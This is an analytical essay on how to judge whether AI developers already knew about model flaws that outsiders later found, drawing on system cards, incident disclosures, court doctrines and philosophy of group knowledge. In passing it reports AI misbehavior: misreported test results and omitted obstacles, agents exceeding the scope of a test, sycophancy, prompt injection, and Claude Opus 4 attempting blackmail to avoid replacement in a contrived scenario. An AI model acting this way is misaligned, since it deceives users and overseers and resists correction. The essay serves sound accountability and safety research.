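# Did the developer already know? Telling unanticipated AI behaviors from known but undisclosed ones

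## Why it matters whether the developer already knew

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their large AI models before releasing them. Users, journalists, academics and security researchers outside these companies later find flaws, such as a model inventing sources, flattering people, or hiding a mistake in the code it was writing. An outside discovery is a flaw of this sort that someone other than the developer first made public.

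When outsiders find a serious flaw in a model, people commonly conclude that its developer thought it was safer or better behaved than it was. This conclusion assumes that the developer did not know about the flaw when it released the model. People often don't state this assumption, let alone check it.

Suppose a coding assistant tells users their tests passed when the tests failed, and users post screenshots a week after launch. Perhaps nobody at the company had seen this happen. Perhaps a tester had logged forty cases in ten thousand conversations, and the people in charge of the release thought that number tolerable and shipped the product. Or perhaps they did all this and also cut the finding from the published safety document. The screenshots look the same in all three cases, but the developer was mistaken about what the model does only in the first.

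The terms used to describe AI flaws sometimes imply that the developer didn't know about them. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), a proposal for how researchers should report problems, defines a flaw as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the intent and scope of the design. This leaves unclear who must find the behavior unexpected. Users will still run into a flaw that the developer expected, measured and wrote down.

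### How a model reaches the public

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published in May 2025, describes OpenAI's release process in some detail. It is a postmortem, a developer's account of what went wrong, in this case with an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) compared it to the reports engineers write after an outage. It covers one company at one time, and OpenAI announced changes to the process in the same document, but it shows the points at which somebody could notice a flaw.

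The first stage is training, in which engineers fine-tune a base model on examples of ideal responses and then run reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers who choose and weigh those signals are the first people who could see a flaw, if they read the answers. They leave behind run records and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. An investigator can test a checkpoint long afterwards and establish that the flaw was already there, but still not know whether anybody had looked.

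The company then puts the candidate model through automated evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule. At OpenAI these covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with separate safety evaluations for severe harms such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The evaluation team sees the scores, but there can be much more on record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists test datasets, prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of model outputs among the things a company could show an auditor. A flaw can appear in those logs without anyone reading them. Even if it shows up in the scores, the company may not act on it. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had used its tests for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception more to follow overall progress than to block a launch.

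People test the model too. Experienced staff at OpenAI spend time with each new model before launch, in sessions they call "vibe checks", and the only record of what they notice may be a remark in a message thread. Red teaming is more organized. The developer pays people, some on staff and some outside, to try to provoke failures. When an outside red teamer reports a failure, the company learns of it, but the public may not. Government institutes do similar work. Brundage and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart found safety issues before release, which developers then fixed. Outside red teamers and government institutes may keep copies of their findings that the company does not control.

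The company then runs A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users may encounter a flaw before anyone else outside the company does, but the company mostly sees their experience as totals, which hide rare failures.

Employees may also be using the model by this time. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (thezvi, July 2026) discusses OpenAI's report that it had taken an internal model offline after running into serious problems with it. Internal use produces incident reports and tickets, often dated. Since September 2026, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The company says it will publish simple cases within six business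 days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, though complex ones can take longer.

The decision makers, who have authority to release, delay, withdraw or disclose, cannot read every log, so they depend on what others report to them. Proof that a tester knew about a behavior is not proof that the decision makers did, or vice versa. Approval emails, decision logs and board minutes are the best guide to what they were told. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on determining whether to accept a systemic risk, so some record of that determination ought to exist, at least for the gravest dangers.

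Developers publish a system card with a major release to report the model's testing, known limits and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reported that the model had regressed in longer test conversations about tracking and surveillance. It also reported that, in one set of tests without the usual production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. If someone had announced in October that Opus 5.5 had got worse at turning away people who want to track someone, Anthropic would already have published that finding. OpenAI likewise disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, in a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

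Later updates have tended to leave a thinner public record. In 2025 OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for big launches. But it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model's release, and it admitted that its release notes for the latest one lacked detail. Practice seems to have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers an update to two existing models and reports how they perform in cases flagged by users. Complaints that arrive after release can therefore lead to documented tests.

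### What outsiders can see

Most of these records never leave the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators have only the same access as ordinary users. The few who get access before release rarely have more than a few weeks, and sometimes have only days. They work under confidential contracts that cover, among other things, whether they may publish. A reader can seldom tell from public material alone whether the company softened a bad result or left it out.

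*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the comparison is rough because the team rewrote its criteria and changed the set of companies. The more useful finding is that developers tend to publish evaluation results, but with too little about the method for an outsider to repeat the test.

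Developers also write about different things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from five developers, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 material describes tests for deception and sycophancy (flattery), while Meta's Llama 4 material emphasized topics including environmental footprint and fine-tuning. When a flaw is missing from a card, the company may never have seen it, or may not write about flaws of that type.

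Individual incidents are even harder to find in these documents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes a September 2026 post in which OpenAI called for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Misalignment here means behavior that goes against what the developer or user wants. A property is a tendency that testers can measure and report in a system card. An incident is a single event that may happen months after the card is published, and OpenAI complained that the industry had no agreed rule for when to report one.

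### First published and first noticed

For these reasons, the date of an outside discovery shows when outsiders first published the flaw, but not who first noticed it.

Security researchers deliberately tell the vendor about a flaw before they tell the public. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the vendor a reasonable time to fix the flaw before publishing, so the vendor has known about it for a while by then. AI flaws are reported less consistently. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes some finders who email a developer and never hear back, and others who go straight to social media. If one person emails the developer in March and another posts the same flaw in June, the post looks new to everyone, including the developer. Knowledge of flaws also spreads poorly between companies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh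 and Longpre, 2026), which announces a shared reporting system, complains that finders report flaws to only one company even when the flaws affect everyone. One developer may therefore have a flaw on file while a rival with the same flaw has never heard of it.

Developers also hold their findings for months. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six cases of unexpected or concerning behavior in its models. It had observed them over the previous six months, according to Anews' *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting ‘misaligned’ behavior* (2026), though Asianet Newsable dates the earliest to October, which would make the delay closer to a year. OpenAI described the six as an initial set and not a comprehensive account of known issues, which suggests it knew of others. If an outsider had published one of the six in August, it would have looked like something the company had missed.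 Something similar had happened on September 5, when OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it calls the "wiki incident", a day after outside researchers published a report on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Developers do not always learn of a behavior first. AISI began a routine cyber evaluation on July 25, 2026, and on August 3 it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. By that account, the developer learned of the behavior from the outside evaluator. A developer may also release a model without knowing of a flaw, then learn of it before publication and keep selling the model.

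### Optimism, known risks and concealment

Unrealistic optimism means expecting better outcomes than the evidence available at the time supports. Even a developer that knew nothing about a flaw may not have been unrealistically optimistic. If it ran sensible tests and got clean results, the evidence supported its expectations, even though they turned out to be wrong. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 30 writers, says that testing has also become less reliable, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

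Taking a known risk is different again. The same survey reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Someone may think that decision reckless, but calling it optimistic would require more, such as evidence that the companies overrated the safeguards.

Concealment is about what a company tells other people. Its staff can have an accurate, even gloomy, view of a model while the company describes it cheerfully in public. A company that accepts a risk and releases the model can still choose whether to disclose that risk in the system card, so the decisions to release and to disclose should be judged separately.

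The two cases also need different remedies. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies' own evaluations fall short because developers have a limited ability to anticipate the risks of what they build, and because they have incentives to be less cautious, including pressure on safety teams to sign off early. Better tests help with the first problem but much less with the second, where the tests may have worked and someone overrode the results.

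Actual cases can contain some of each. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI attributed its 2026 incidents partly to insufficient security controls and partly to models advancing faster than it had expected. The second explanation comes close to an admission of optimism. But two employees had warned top executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Warning about monitoring is not the same as foreseeing the incidents, but it does make it too simple to say that the builders did not know.

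Several kinds of evidence help sort out such cases. System cards and other release documents show what the company had put in writing by launch. Messages, test logs and minutes from the time, if they surface at all, can show who had seen what before anyone knew the outcome. Postmortems come later and from an interested party, so they need checking against the accounts of employees, evaluators and journalists. Research papers and old user complaints may show that people outside the company already knew about the flaw. Occasionally there is also evidence that the company did not know, such as an emergency fix that it would not have needed if it had been forewarned.

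## Settling what would count as having known

Two people can read the same test log and disagree about whether the company "knew", because one means that a tester had seen something similar and the other means that the chief executive understood the problem before launch. Before collecting evidence, an investigator should decide which flaw the question is about, whose knowledge counts, and by what date they had to know.

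### The flaw, the people and the date

A developer has category knowledge if it knows that models can show a type of flaw, such as flattery, but hasn't seen it in this model. It has specific knowledge if it has observed the flaw in this model or a close predecessor. Nearly all large developers have category knowledge of the familiar flaws, so proving it does little to show that a developer had specific knowledge.

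Specific knowledge can be incomplete too. Suppose a company's tests found wrong drug doses in one answer out of 10,000, and users then find them in one out of 50. The company knew about the flaw but badly underestimated its frequency, which may have mattered most in the decision to release. People can also misjudge severity. Staff may see a model that agrees too readily as mildly irritating, without having considered a user who wants to hear that he can stop taking his medication.

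For almost any flaw, whether the developer counts as having known about it depends on how broadly the flaw is described. A developer accused of hiding a flaw can say it always warned people that models make mistakes, and if accused of carelessness, it can say nobody had ever tried that exact prompt. A sensible rule is to describe the flaw using only details that would have changed someone's decision, such as a developer's decision to delay the release or add a safeguard, or a user's decision to do the task another way. This usually excludes the exact wording of a prompt but often includes how frequently the flaw occurs.

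Whose knowledge counts depends on the accusation. If the accusation is that the company was too optimistic, what matters most is what the people who judged the model ready knew. If it is that the company ignored its own staff, the accuser needs evidence both that a tester or team saw the flaw and that the decision makers got the warning.

Whether a developer already knew of a flaw depends on the date chosen, which could be that of training, release, outside discovery or disclosure. A claim about the developer's optimism at launch should be judged by what it knew on the release date. A claim about its silence should be judged over the period between the day it learned of the flaw and the day it told the public. A developer that noticed a flaw during training may not have known of it at release, because its researchers may have wrongly believed that a later change fixed it.

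### Two scales

Words like "ignored" and "covered up" run together what a developer knew and what it did about it. Two separate scales keep these apart.

The state of knowledge depends on how everyone involved would have answered the question "Does this model do this?" on the chosen date. The flaw was known if the decision makers would have said yes and had specific knowledge to back it up, or if they had understood a warning about it and overridden it. It was an unheeded signal if someone at the developer had seen a sign of it, but the decision makers never received the report or did not understand it.

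The flaw was unexamined if the best answer anyone could have given was "It might, but we haven't checked." To show this, an investigator needs proof, perhaps from a published paper, that people could foresee this type of flaw by then, and proof that the developer did not test this model for it.

A flaw was unanticipated if nobody at the developer had observed or expected it. This includes flaws that sensible tests had missed. If nobody at the developer had thought of a flaw that would have occurred to anyone who followed the research, both "unanticipated" and "unexamined" fit, but "unexamined" is the better label because it records that the developer could have looked.

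The other scale covers what the developer did. "Fixed" and "accepted" describe what it did about the model, and "disclosed" and "withheld" describe what it told the public, so a known flaw usually gets one label from each pair. A flaw counts as fixed if the developer changed the model or added a safeguard, and a retest confirmed that the flaw was gone. Without that confirmation, the developer only attempted a fix. A flaw counts as accepted if the decision makers knew of it and chose to release the model anyway. This includes any part of a flaw that they knew remained after a partial fix.

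A developer disclosed a flaw if it described the flaw to the public specifically enough for a user to recognize it. A notice that AI can make mistakes is too general to meet this standard. The developer withheld the flaw if it knew about it and did not tell the public, even if it told a regulator or the affected customers.

Crossing the two scales gives sixteen combinations, several of which are impossible or happen only by accident.

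| State of knowledge | Fixed | Accepted | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated | Only by luck, as a side effect of other work | Impossible | Impossible until the developer learns of it | Impossible until the developer learns of it |
| Unexamined | By luck, or through a general safeguard | Decision makers can accept the gap in testing, but not the flaw itself | The developer can say that it did not test | The developer can hide the gap in testing, but not the flaw |
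| Unheeded signal | An engineer may have fixed it without telling the decision makers | Impossible, since the decision makers had no choice to make | Rare, but a finding can sit in an appendix they never read | An employee may have kept it from the decision makers, who themselves hid nothing |
| Known | The developer changed the model and retested it | The decision makers released it with the flaw | Users could recognize the flaw from what the developer published | The developer kept it from the public |

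A critic who has shown only that a developer failed to test for a flaw can object to the missing test and to any attempt to hide the omission. To say that the developer hid the flaw itself, the critic needs proof that someone there knew about it.

### How courts have handled the same difficulty

Courts have long had to decide what people and companies knew, and they distinguish actual from constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge is what someone was aware of. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats someone as knowing because a reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. In a much-quoted passage from *Essex Nat'l Bank v. Hurley* (1926), the First Circuit, an American federal appeals court, said that someone with notice of facts that would make a prudent person inquire has notice of whatever a diligent inquiry would have found.

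Constructive knowledge fits a developer that received five worrying transcripts from a red teamer and never reran the prompts. But it is a rule about who bears the consequences, and it covers people who did *not* know. A company that should have known about a flaw but didn't may be a clear case of unrealistic optimism. A critic who proves constructive knowledge may think this shows that the company knew, when it actually strengthens the case that the company was too optimistic. It is also hard to say what counts as a diligent inquiry into a model that accepts any text, because there is always another prompt to try.

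Willful blindness is a stricter standard. In the 1990s Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no U.S. patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and reported that he had found no infringement.

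In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known about the patent. To be treated as knowing a fact, a defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, where a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not. It rejected the lower court's test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too loose.

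The AI equivalent of Pentalpha's lawyer would be an outside evaluator hired by a developer that steers the evaluator away from the one setting where its staff expect trouble, then publishes the clean report. Outsiders can easily overuse this comparison, though. Category knowledge nearly meets the first requirement by itself, since most developers think it highly probable that a new model will sometimes invent facts. The accusation therefore depends mostly on showing deliberate avoidance, and gaps in testing often have more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of time.

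Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He argued that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is not so. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of criminal law that the majority discussed, treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. That exception would cover a sincere optimist at an AI company, but not someone who is willfully blind, because she expects bad news and is avoiding it. Proof of willful blindness therefore makes the developer more blameworthy and weakens the claim that it was optimistic. On the scale above, such a flaw is unexamined, with a note that the developer chose not to look. Kennedy also observed that the facts behind a charge of willful blindness are often evidence of ordinary knowledge.

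Neither doctrine deals with a company where several people each hold part of the answer. American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England, withdrew more than that in a single visit 31 times in 1983 and 1984. Each time, he handed a teller two to four checks, each for under $10,000. The bank filed no reports at the time. At its trial, the judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew the rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for having a poor communications network.

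Judge Bownes (1987), in *United States v. Bank of New England*, upheld the instruction on appeal. He reasoned that because corporations compartmentalize knowledge, they cannot plead innocence on the ground that no one person had enough of it to grasp its meaning. But the employees' combined knowledge was not enough to convict the bank, because the prosecution also had to prove willfulness, either in an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference". A former teller also testified that one individual, a head teller, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

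Bownes also let the jury treat what the bank did afterwards as a clue to its earlier state of mind. The bank learned in August 1984 that investigators were looking at McDonough, but it reported nothing until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. What a developer does after outsiders discover a behavior can likewise be evidence of what it knew before, though a slow response may only mean that the company is disorganized.

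AI developers divide knowledge in much the same way. The people who design the reward signals may know that a new one favors agreeable answers. Those running the A/B tests may know users give these answers more thumbs up, and support staff may know some customers complain about flattery. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knew it had trained its model to flatter people. That may be the right answer about liability, but it is wrong as a description of what anyone expected at launch, because nobody had combined these facts, and the decision makers may have been sincerely and even foolishly optimistic.

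### Can a company know what nobody in it knows?

Philosophers disagree about whether adding up the pieces in this way produces real knowledge. Jennifer Lackey argues in *The Epistemology of Groups* that a group's beliefs depend on those of certain members. According to Dunn's review of the book, she holds that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its "operative members" believe it and their reasons for believing it do not badly conflict. Operative members are roughly those with authority over the matter, such as a company's board. In *Critical Notice*, Ball imagines two companies made up of the same people with the same beliefs, but the chief executive of each is a junior employee in the other. The two companies may well believe different things.

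Lackey argues partly against the view that a group believes whatever its members agree to accept. On that view, if a tobacco company's directors all knew that smoking was dangerous but agreed to accept that it was safe, the company would not be lying when it said so. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* makes the related argument that a company cannot get rid of evidence its members possess by refusing to acknowledge it. Likewise, an AI developer cannot stop knowing about a flaw by approving a document that calls the flaw immaterial.

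One of Lackey's examples resembles the Bank of New England problem. One police officer knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. A second, who lives next door to the family, knows that Jimmy went out that morning in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third has seen a boy of that age, in that kind of shirt, walking with a man in a park. None of them knows what the others know. If information counts as group knowledge whenever members could access it, the police department knows that the boy in the park is probably Jimmy. Lackey thinks this is wrong because it erases the difference between what a group knows and what it should have known.

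Lackey's opponents include Alexander Bird, who holds in *When is There a Group that Knows?* that a group can know something that no member is aware of. He draws on theories of cognition spread across several people. Hiller and Randall (2022) defend a version of his view in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*. They concede that the department in Lackey's story does not know. But they change the story so that all officers must send their reports to a central computer, which matches them, switches on a light and prints the result. They argue that the department now knows, even if nobody has read the printout. If the computer breaks down without anyone noticing, the department does not know, although the officers' minds are exactly as before. On their view, whether a group knows something depends on whether it has a working system designed to handle that kind of information.

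Nagel (2023) gives a similar example about Google in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*. She thinks Google knows where she ate dinner at a conference, because she used its search and maps and its later dealings with her changed as a result. She doubts that the people who run Google have any belief about her dinner. But she is unsure how well our ordinary ways of judging what people know apply to an entity like Google.

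The two sides agree about AI developers more often than one might expect. If a flaw appears in a million conversation logs that nobody has read and no program has searched, the company does not know about it on either Lackey's view or Hiller and Randall's. They disagree about automated monitoring. Suppose a program detects that a model is flattering users and sends an alert to the release team, who never open it. The company knew about the flattery on Hiller and Randall's view, but not on Lackey's. Lackey's answer is better for judging optimism, since an unopened alert cannot have changed what anybody expected. Hiller and Randall's is more useful for judging whether the company should have acted, because the company built the monitor to find out about such flaws. This case is closest to an unheeded signal, although no person saw the signal.

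One objection to giving authority so much weight comes from Simion (2022), a review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, which imagines a country where almost everyone except the king and his government knows that witches do not exist. It seems right to say that the people of this country know there are no witches. Similarly, everyone in an AI company's safety department might know about a flaw when only the executives do not. Then it is clearer to write "the safety staff knew and the executives did not" than to argue over whether "the company" knew.

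Nagel objects that a tobacco company could pack its board with people who have never heard that smoking is harmful. On Lackey's account, the company might then sincerely believe that smoking is safe, but it would be no less responsible. AI executives may similarly be ignorant because they arranged for bad news to go elsewhere, so it is worth asking who set up the reporting lines when decision makers turn out not to have known.

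### One flaw under five descriptions

Suppose that on March 1 a company releases an assistant that summarizes documents. On May 14 a lawyer publishes the results of having it summarize 100 long contracts. The assistant invented a clause in 22 of the summaries, and in 20 of those the clause favored whoever had uploaded the contract. For example, a tenant might read that she could leave early without a penalty.

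If the flaw is that "the model makes things up", the company certainly knew at release. Its system card gave a general warning about this, and everyone who approved the release had read it.

If the flaw is that "the model invents details when it summarizes documents", the answer is still yes. In February the company had tested the assistant on 2,000 short documents and found an invented detail in 30 of the summaries, or 1.5%. The decision makers saw this figure, accepted it, and withheld it from the system card.

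Suppose the flaw is that the model invents clauses in long contracts. One red teamer had seen this once and filed a ticket, but a colleague closed it as ordinary hallucination. This counts as an unheeded signal because the red teamer knew about the flaw but the decision makers did not.

The answer changes to "did not know" once the description includes the frequency. Nobody had seen the assistant invent clauses in about a fifth of long contracts, because nobody had tested it on a set of them. The company could have foreseen that longer documents might be harder, so the rate was unexamined. If the decision makers assumed that the 1.5% rate would hold for contracts fifty times as long, they may have been unrealistically optimistic, even though they knew that the model made things up.

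The narrowest description adds that the invented clauses favor the user. Nobody at the company had seen this or thought of it. A critic might reply that flattery was a familiar flaw and this is just a new instance of it. To change the verdict from "unanticipated" to "unexamined", the critic would need something written before March 1 that connects flattery with summaries. The detail belongs in the description because it would change what users do. For example, a tenant who knew about it would check the contract before giving notice.

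Whether the developer knew also depends on the date. At release, the decision makers did not know how often the assistant invented clauses in long contracts. In April, customer support passed eleven complaints about long contracts to the head of product, who read them, realized how common the problem was and left the assistant on sale. So at least one decision maker knew by the time the lawyer published.

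## Reading system cards and other release documents

Once an investigator has settled on the flaw, the people and the date, the easiest thing to check is what the developer had already published. If a system card from before the outside discovery describes the flaw, the developer knew about it. Usually the card describes only something similar, and the investigator has to judge how similar it is.

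### Finding the version people could read at the time

Developers revise system cards after publishing them, so today's copy may include a warning that the company added after an outsider published the flaw. The investigator should therefore find a copy from before the discovery, for example in the Wayback Machine, a web archive that records when it saved each page. That copy is then worth comparing with later ones. Anthropic's cards often open with a changelog, but it lists only the changes that the company decided to mention.

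Some of the listed changes are trivial. In July 2025, Anthropic edited its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to swap a semicolon for a comma. But on September 2 it corrected the results for one of its coding tests, adding that it had published the right ones on August 5 in a document about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. The two documents therefore gave different results for four weeks, and an investigator who read only the original card would have been wrong about what Anthropic believed in mid-August.

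Other corrections affect claims about safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview came out on April 7. Three days later, the company clarified that its red teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. A critic who found a flaw in another component on April 8 could reasonably have thought that Anthropic claimed to have tested it.

On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Anyone who had quoted only the original summary would have overstated Anthropic's concern. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low", as it noted in the card for the 5.1 versions of the two models.

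### Grading the nearest passage

The next step is to find the passage closest to the flaw. It helps to search for what the model does rather than the press's name for it. In May 2025, people on social media complained that Claude Opus 4 was "ratting" on its users, but Anthropic's heading for the same behavior was "High-agency behavior".

The investigator can then grade how well the passage matches the flaw in category, behavior, frequency and severity. Suppose a researcher showed in June 2025 that hidden text on a web page, a form of prompt injection, could make Claude Opus 4 abandon its user's instructions while operating a computer. Anthropic had already reported testing the model on around 600 prompt injection scenarios. The model's attack prevention score was 71% without safeguards and 89% with them.

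| Level | What the passage has to contain | Does the Claude Opus 4 card match? |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The type of flaw | Yes, it has a section on prompt injection |
| Behavior | What the model does, and in what setting | Yes, it describes pop-ups and hidden text that divert the model while it uses a computer |
| Frequency | How often this happens, under stated conditions | With safeguards on, about one attack in nine succeeded |
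| Severity | How much harm it does | The score counts successful attacks, not the damage they cause |

If the researcher's attack worked one time in ten, Anthropic already knew about the problem and had told its users. If it worked nine times in ten, Anthropic still knew about the flaw, but it may have thought the flaw was much rarer than it was, or the researcher may have written a better attack than any of the 600.

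A match proves knowledge and disclosure only at the level it reaches, so a passage that matches in category alone proves very little.

Developers sometimes write that a model lacks a particular flaw. Anthropic reported finding "No serious sycophancy" in Claude Opus 4 and little evidence of sandbagging (hiding abilities during a test). If users had later shown the released model endorsing their delusions, the statement about sycophancy would have been better evidence of misplaced confidence than any omission from the system card, because it records what the company expected. Whether that optimism was unrealistic would still depend on how good the tests were.

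It also matters which version of the model a passage describes. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 come from the final model unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, but some of the most alarming ones come from earlier versions. For example, early candidates readily planned terrorist attacks when instructed to in their system prompts. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset, made other changes, and judged the problem "largely mitigated". If outsiders had later got the released model to do the same thing, Anthropic would have been wrong about how well its fix worked, but it would already have known about the flaw.

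A published passage proves that the people who wrote the card knew about the flaw, but not that the decision makers did. In this case, Anthropic said that the testing in the card had informed its decision to release. It also said that test results on dangerous capabilities had gone to the chief executive, the board, the officer responsible for its scaling policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. That is good evidence that the company's leaders knew the test results on weapons. To show that they also knew about a flaw mentioned in a single sentence deep in a document of more than 100 pages, an investigator would want more evidence, such as an email.

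### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail result

Many people took a finding in the same card for a revelation about Anthropic, though Anthropic itself had published it. The card came out with the model on May 22, 2025, and Fortune (2025) covered it the next day, calling the test "highly contrived".

The testers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the scenario so that its only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. According to Anthropic, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. It attempted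 blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

The 84% is the rate in a scenario built to draw out blackmail, and it doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. In the same card, Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model. Both can be true because a tester has to construct a very unusual situation before the model will blackmail anyone, but in that situation it usually does. When the model had other options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them. It also nearly always acted openly. Earlier Claude models had chosen blackmail too, though less often, so Anthropic wasn't reporting an entirely new flaw.

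The coverage left out much of this. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described headlines that said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail", and a backlash against Anthropic on social media. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline next to a claim that the model deceives strategically more than any other frontier model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had reported that about an early snapshot, not the released model.

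Anthropic found this flaw itself, so the flaw can't show that the company had missed something. On the earlier scales, it was known, accepted and disclosed. A critic could still read the same results and think Anthropic was too relaxed in concluding that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

Suppose instead that in July 2025 a firm had found Claude Opus 4 threatening a manager during routine work, without any instruction to think about its goals. The card would match this incident in category and behavior but not in frequency, because Anthropic had written that the behavior did not seem to reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts. The critic would have a good case that Anthropic had been too optimistic, with the card as the main evidence.

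Goldman worried that the backlash would make other companies less forthcoming. If the public treats a company's own disclosure as an exposé, the company has less reason to disclose again.

### When the document is silent

If no passage describes the flaw or something close to it, the developer may never have seen the flaw, or never tested for it. Its staff may also have seen the flaw and thought it too minor to include, or someone may have cut it from the card. It is also possible that the developer never published a card.

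It is easy to check whether a model had a system card when it was released. Goldman reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release. During those weeks, readers could not infer anything about what Google knew from the lack of a warning. When a late card does mention a flaw, the company may have learned of it from users after the release.

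A system card's description of the tests helps show whether the developer knew about a flaw. If the developer reported a clean result on a test that would probably have caught the flaw, it most likely hadn't seen the flaw. If the card describes no such test, the developer may not have run one, or may have run one and left it out. Readers can rarely tell from the card alone whether the developer left out a finding because staff thought it was minor or because it looked bad.

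An omission is also less suspicious if developers usually leave out a lot. The low scores in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues suggest that they do, so a single omission is weak evidence of a cover-up.

But the index does not measure how many known flaws are missing from system cards. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's file on that company, cites a passage of the Claude 4 card about how Anthropic's web crawler collects training data. This information is useful, but a developer could provide it and still leave out its worst test result. To count the known flaws left out, researchers would need to compare the cards with developers' internal records.

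Risk reports, which some developers now publish between releases, also have gaps. Anthropic's second risk report came out on August 14, 2026, but covered events only up to July 15. If it doesn't mention something that happened on August 1, readers normally can't infer whether Anthropic knew about it, though the company did include at least one problem it discovered after July 15.

The same report explains an omission in the previous one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, for eleven months Anthropic had not applied its biological weapons filters to traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic reviewed the traffic and found no clearly concerning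 misuse. The February report came out during this period. Anthropic now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

If that account is right, the people who wrote the February report had not examined the gap, though the engineers who set up the exemption may have known more. The explanation is Anthropic's own and came six months later, but it is not flattering to the company. An investigator with only the February report could not have told whether the contractors had been overlooked or deliberately left out.

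### Checking a document for omissions

An outsider can still look for signs that something is missing. One way is to compare a card with the previous one. If a developer tested two models in a row for a behavior and the third card doesn't mention it, someone should ask why. Another is to look for admissions that the document is incomplete. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic called the safety failures in its August report a "representative sample", so a failure may have happened even if the report doesn't list it.

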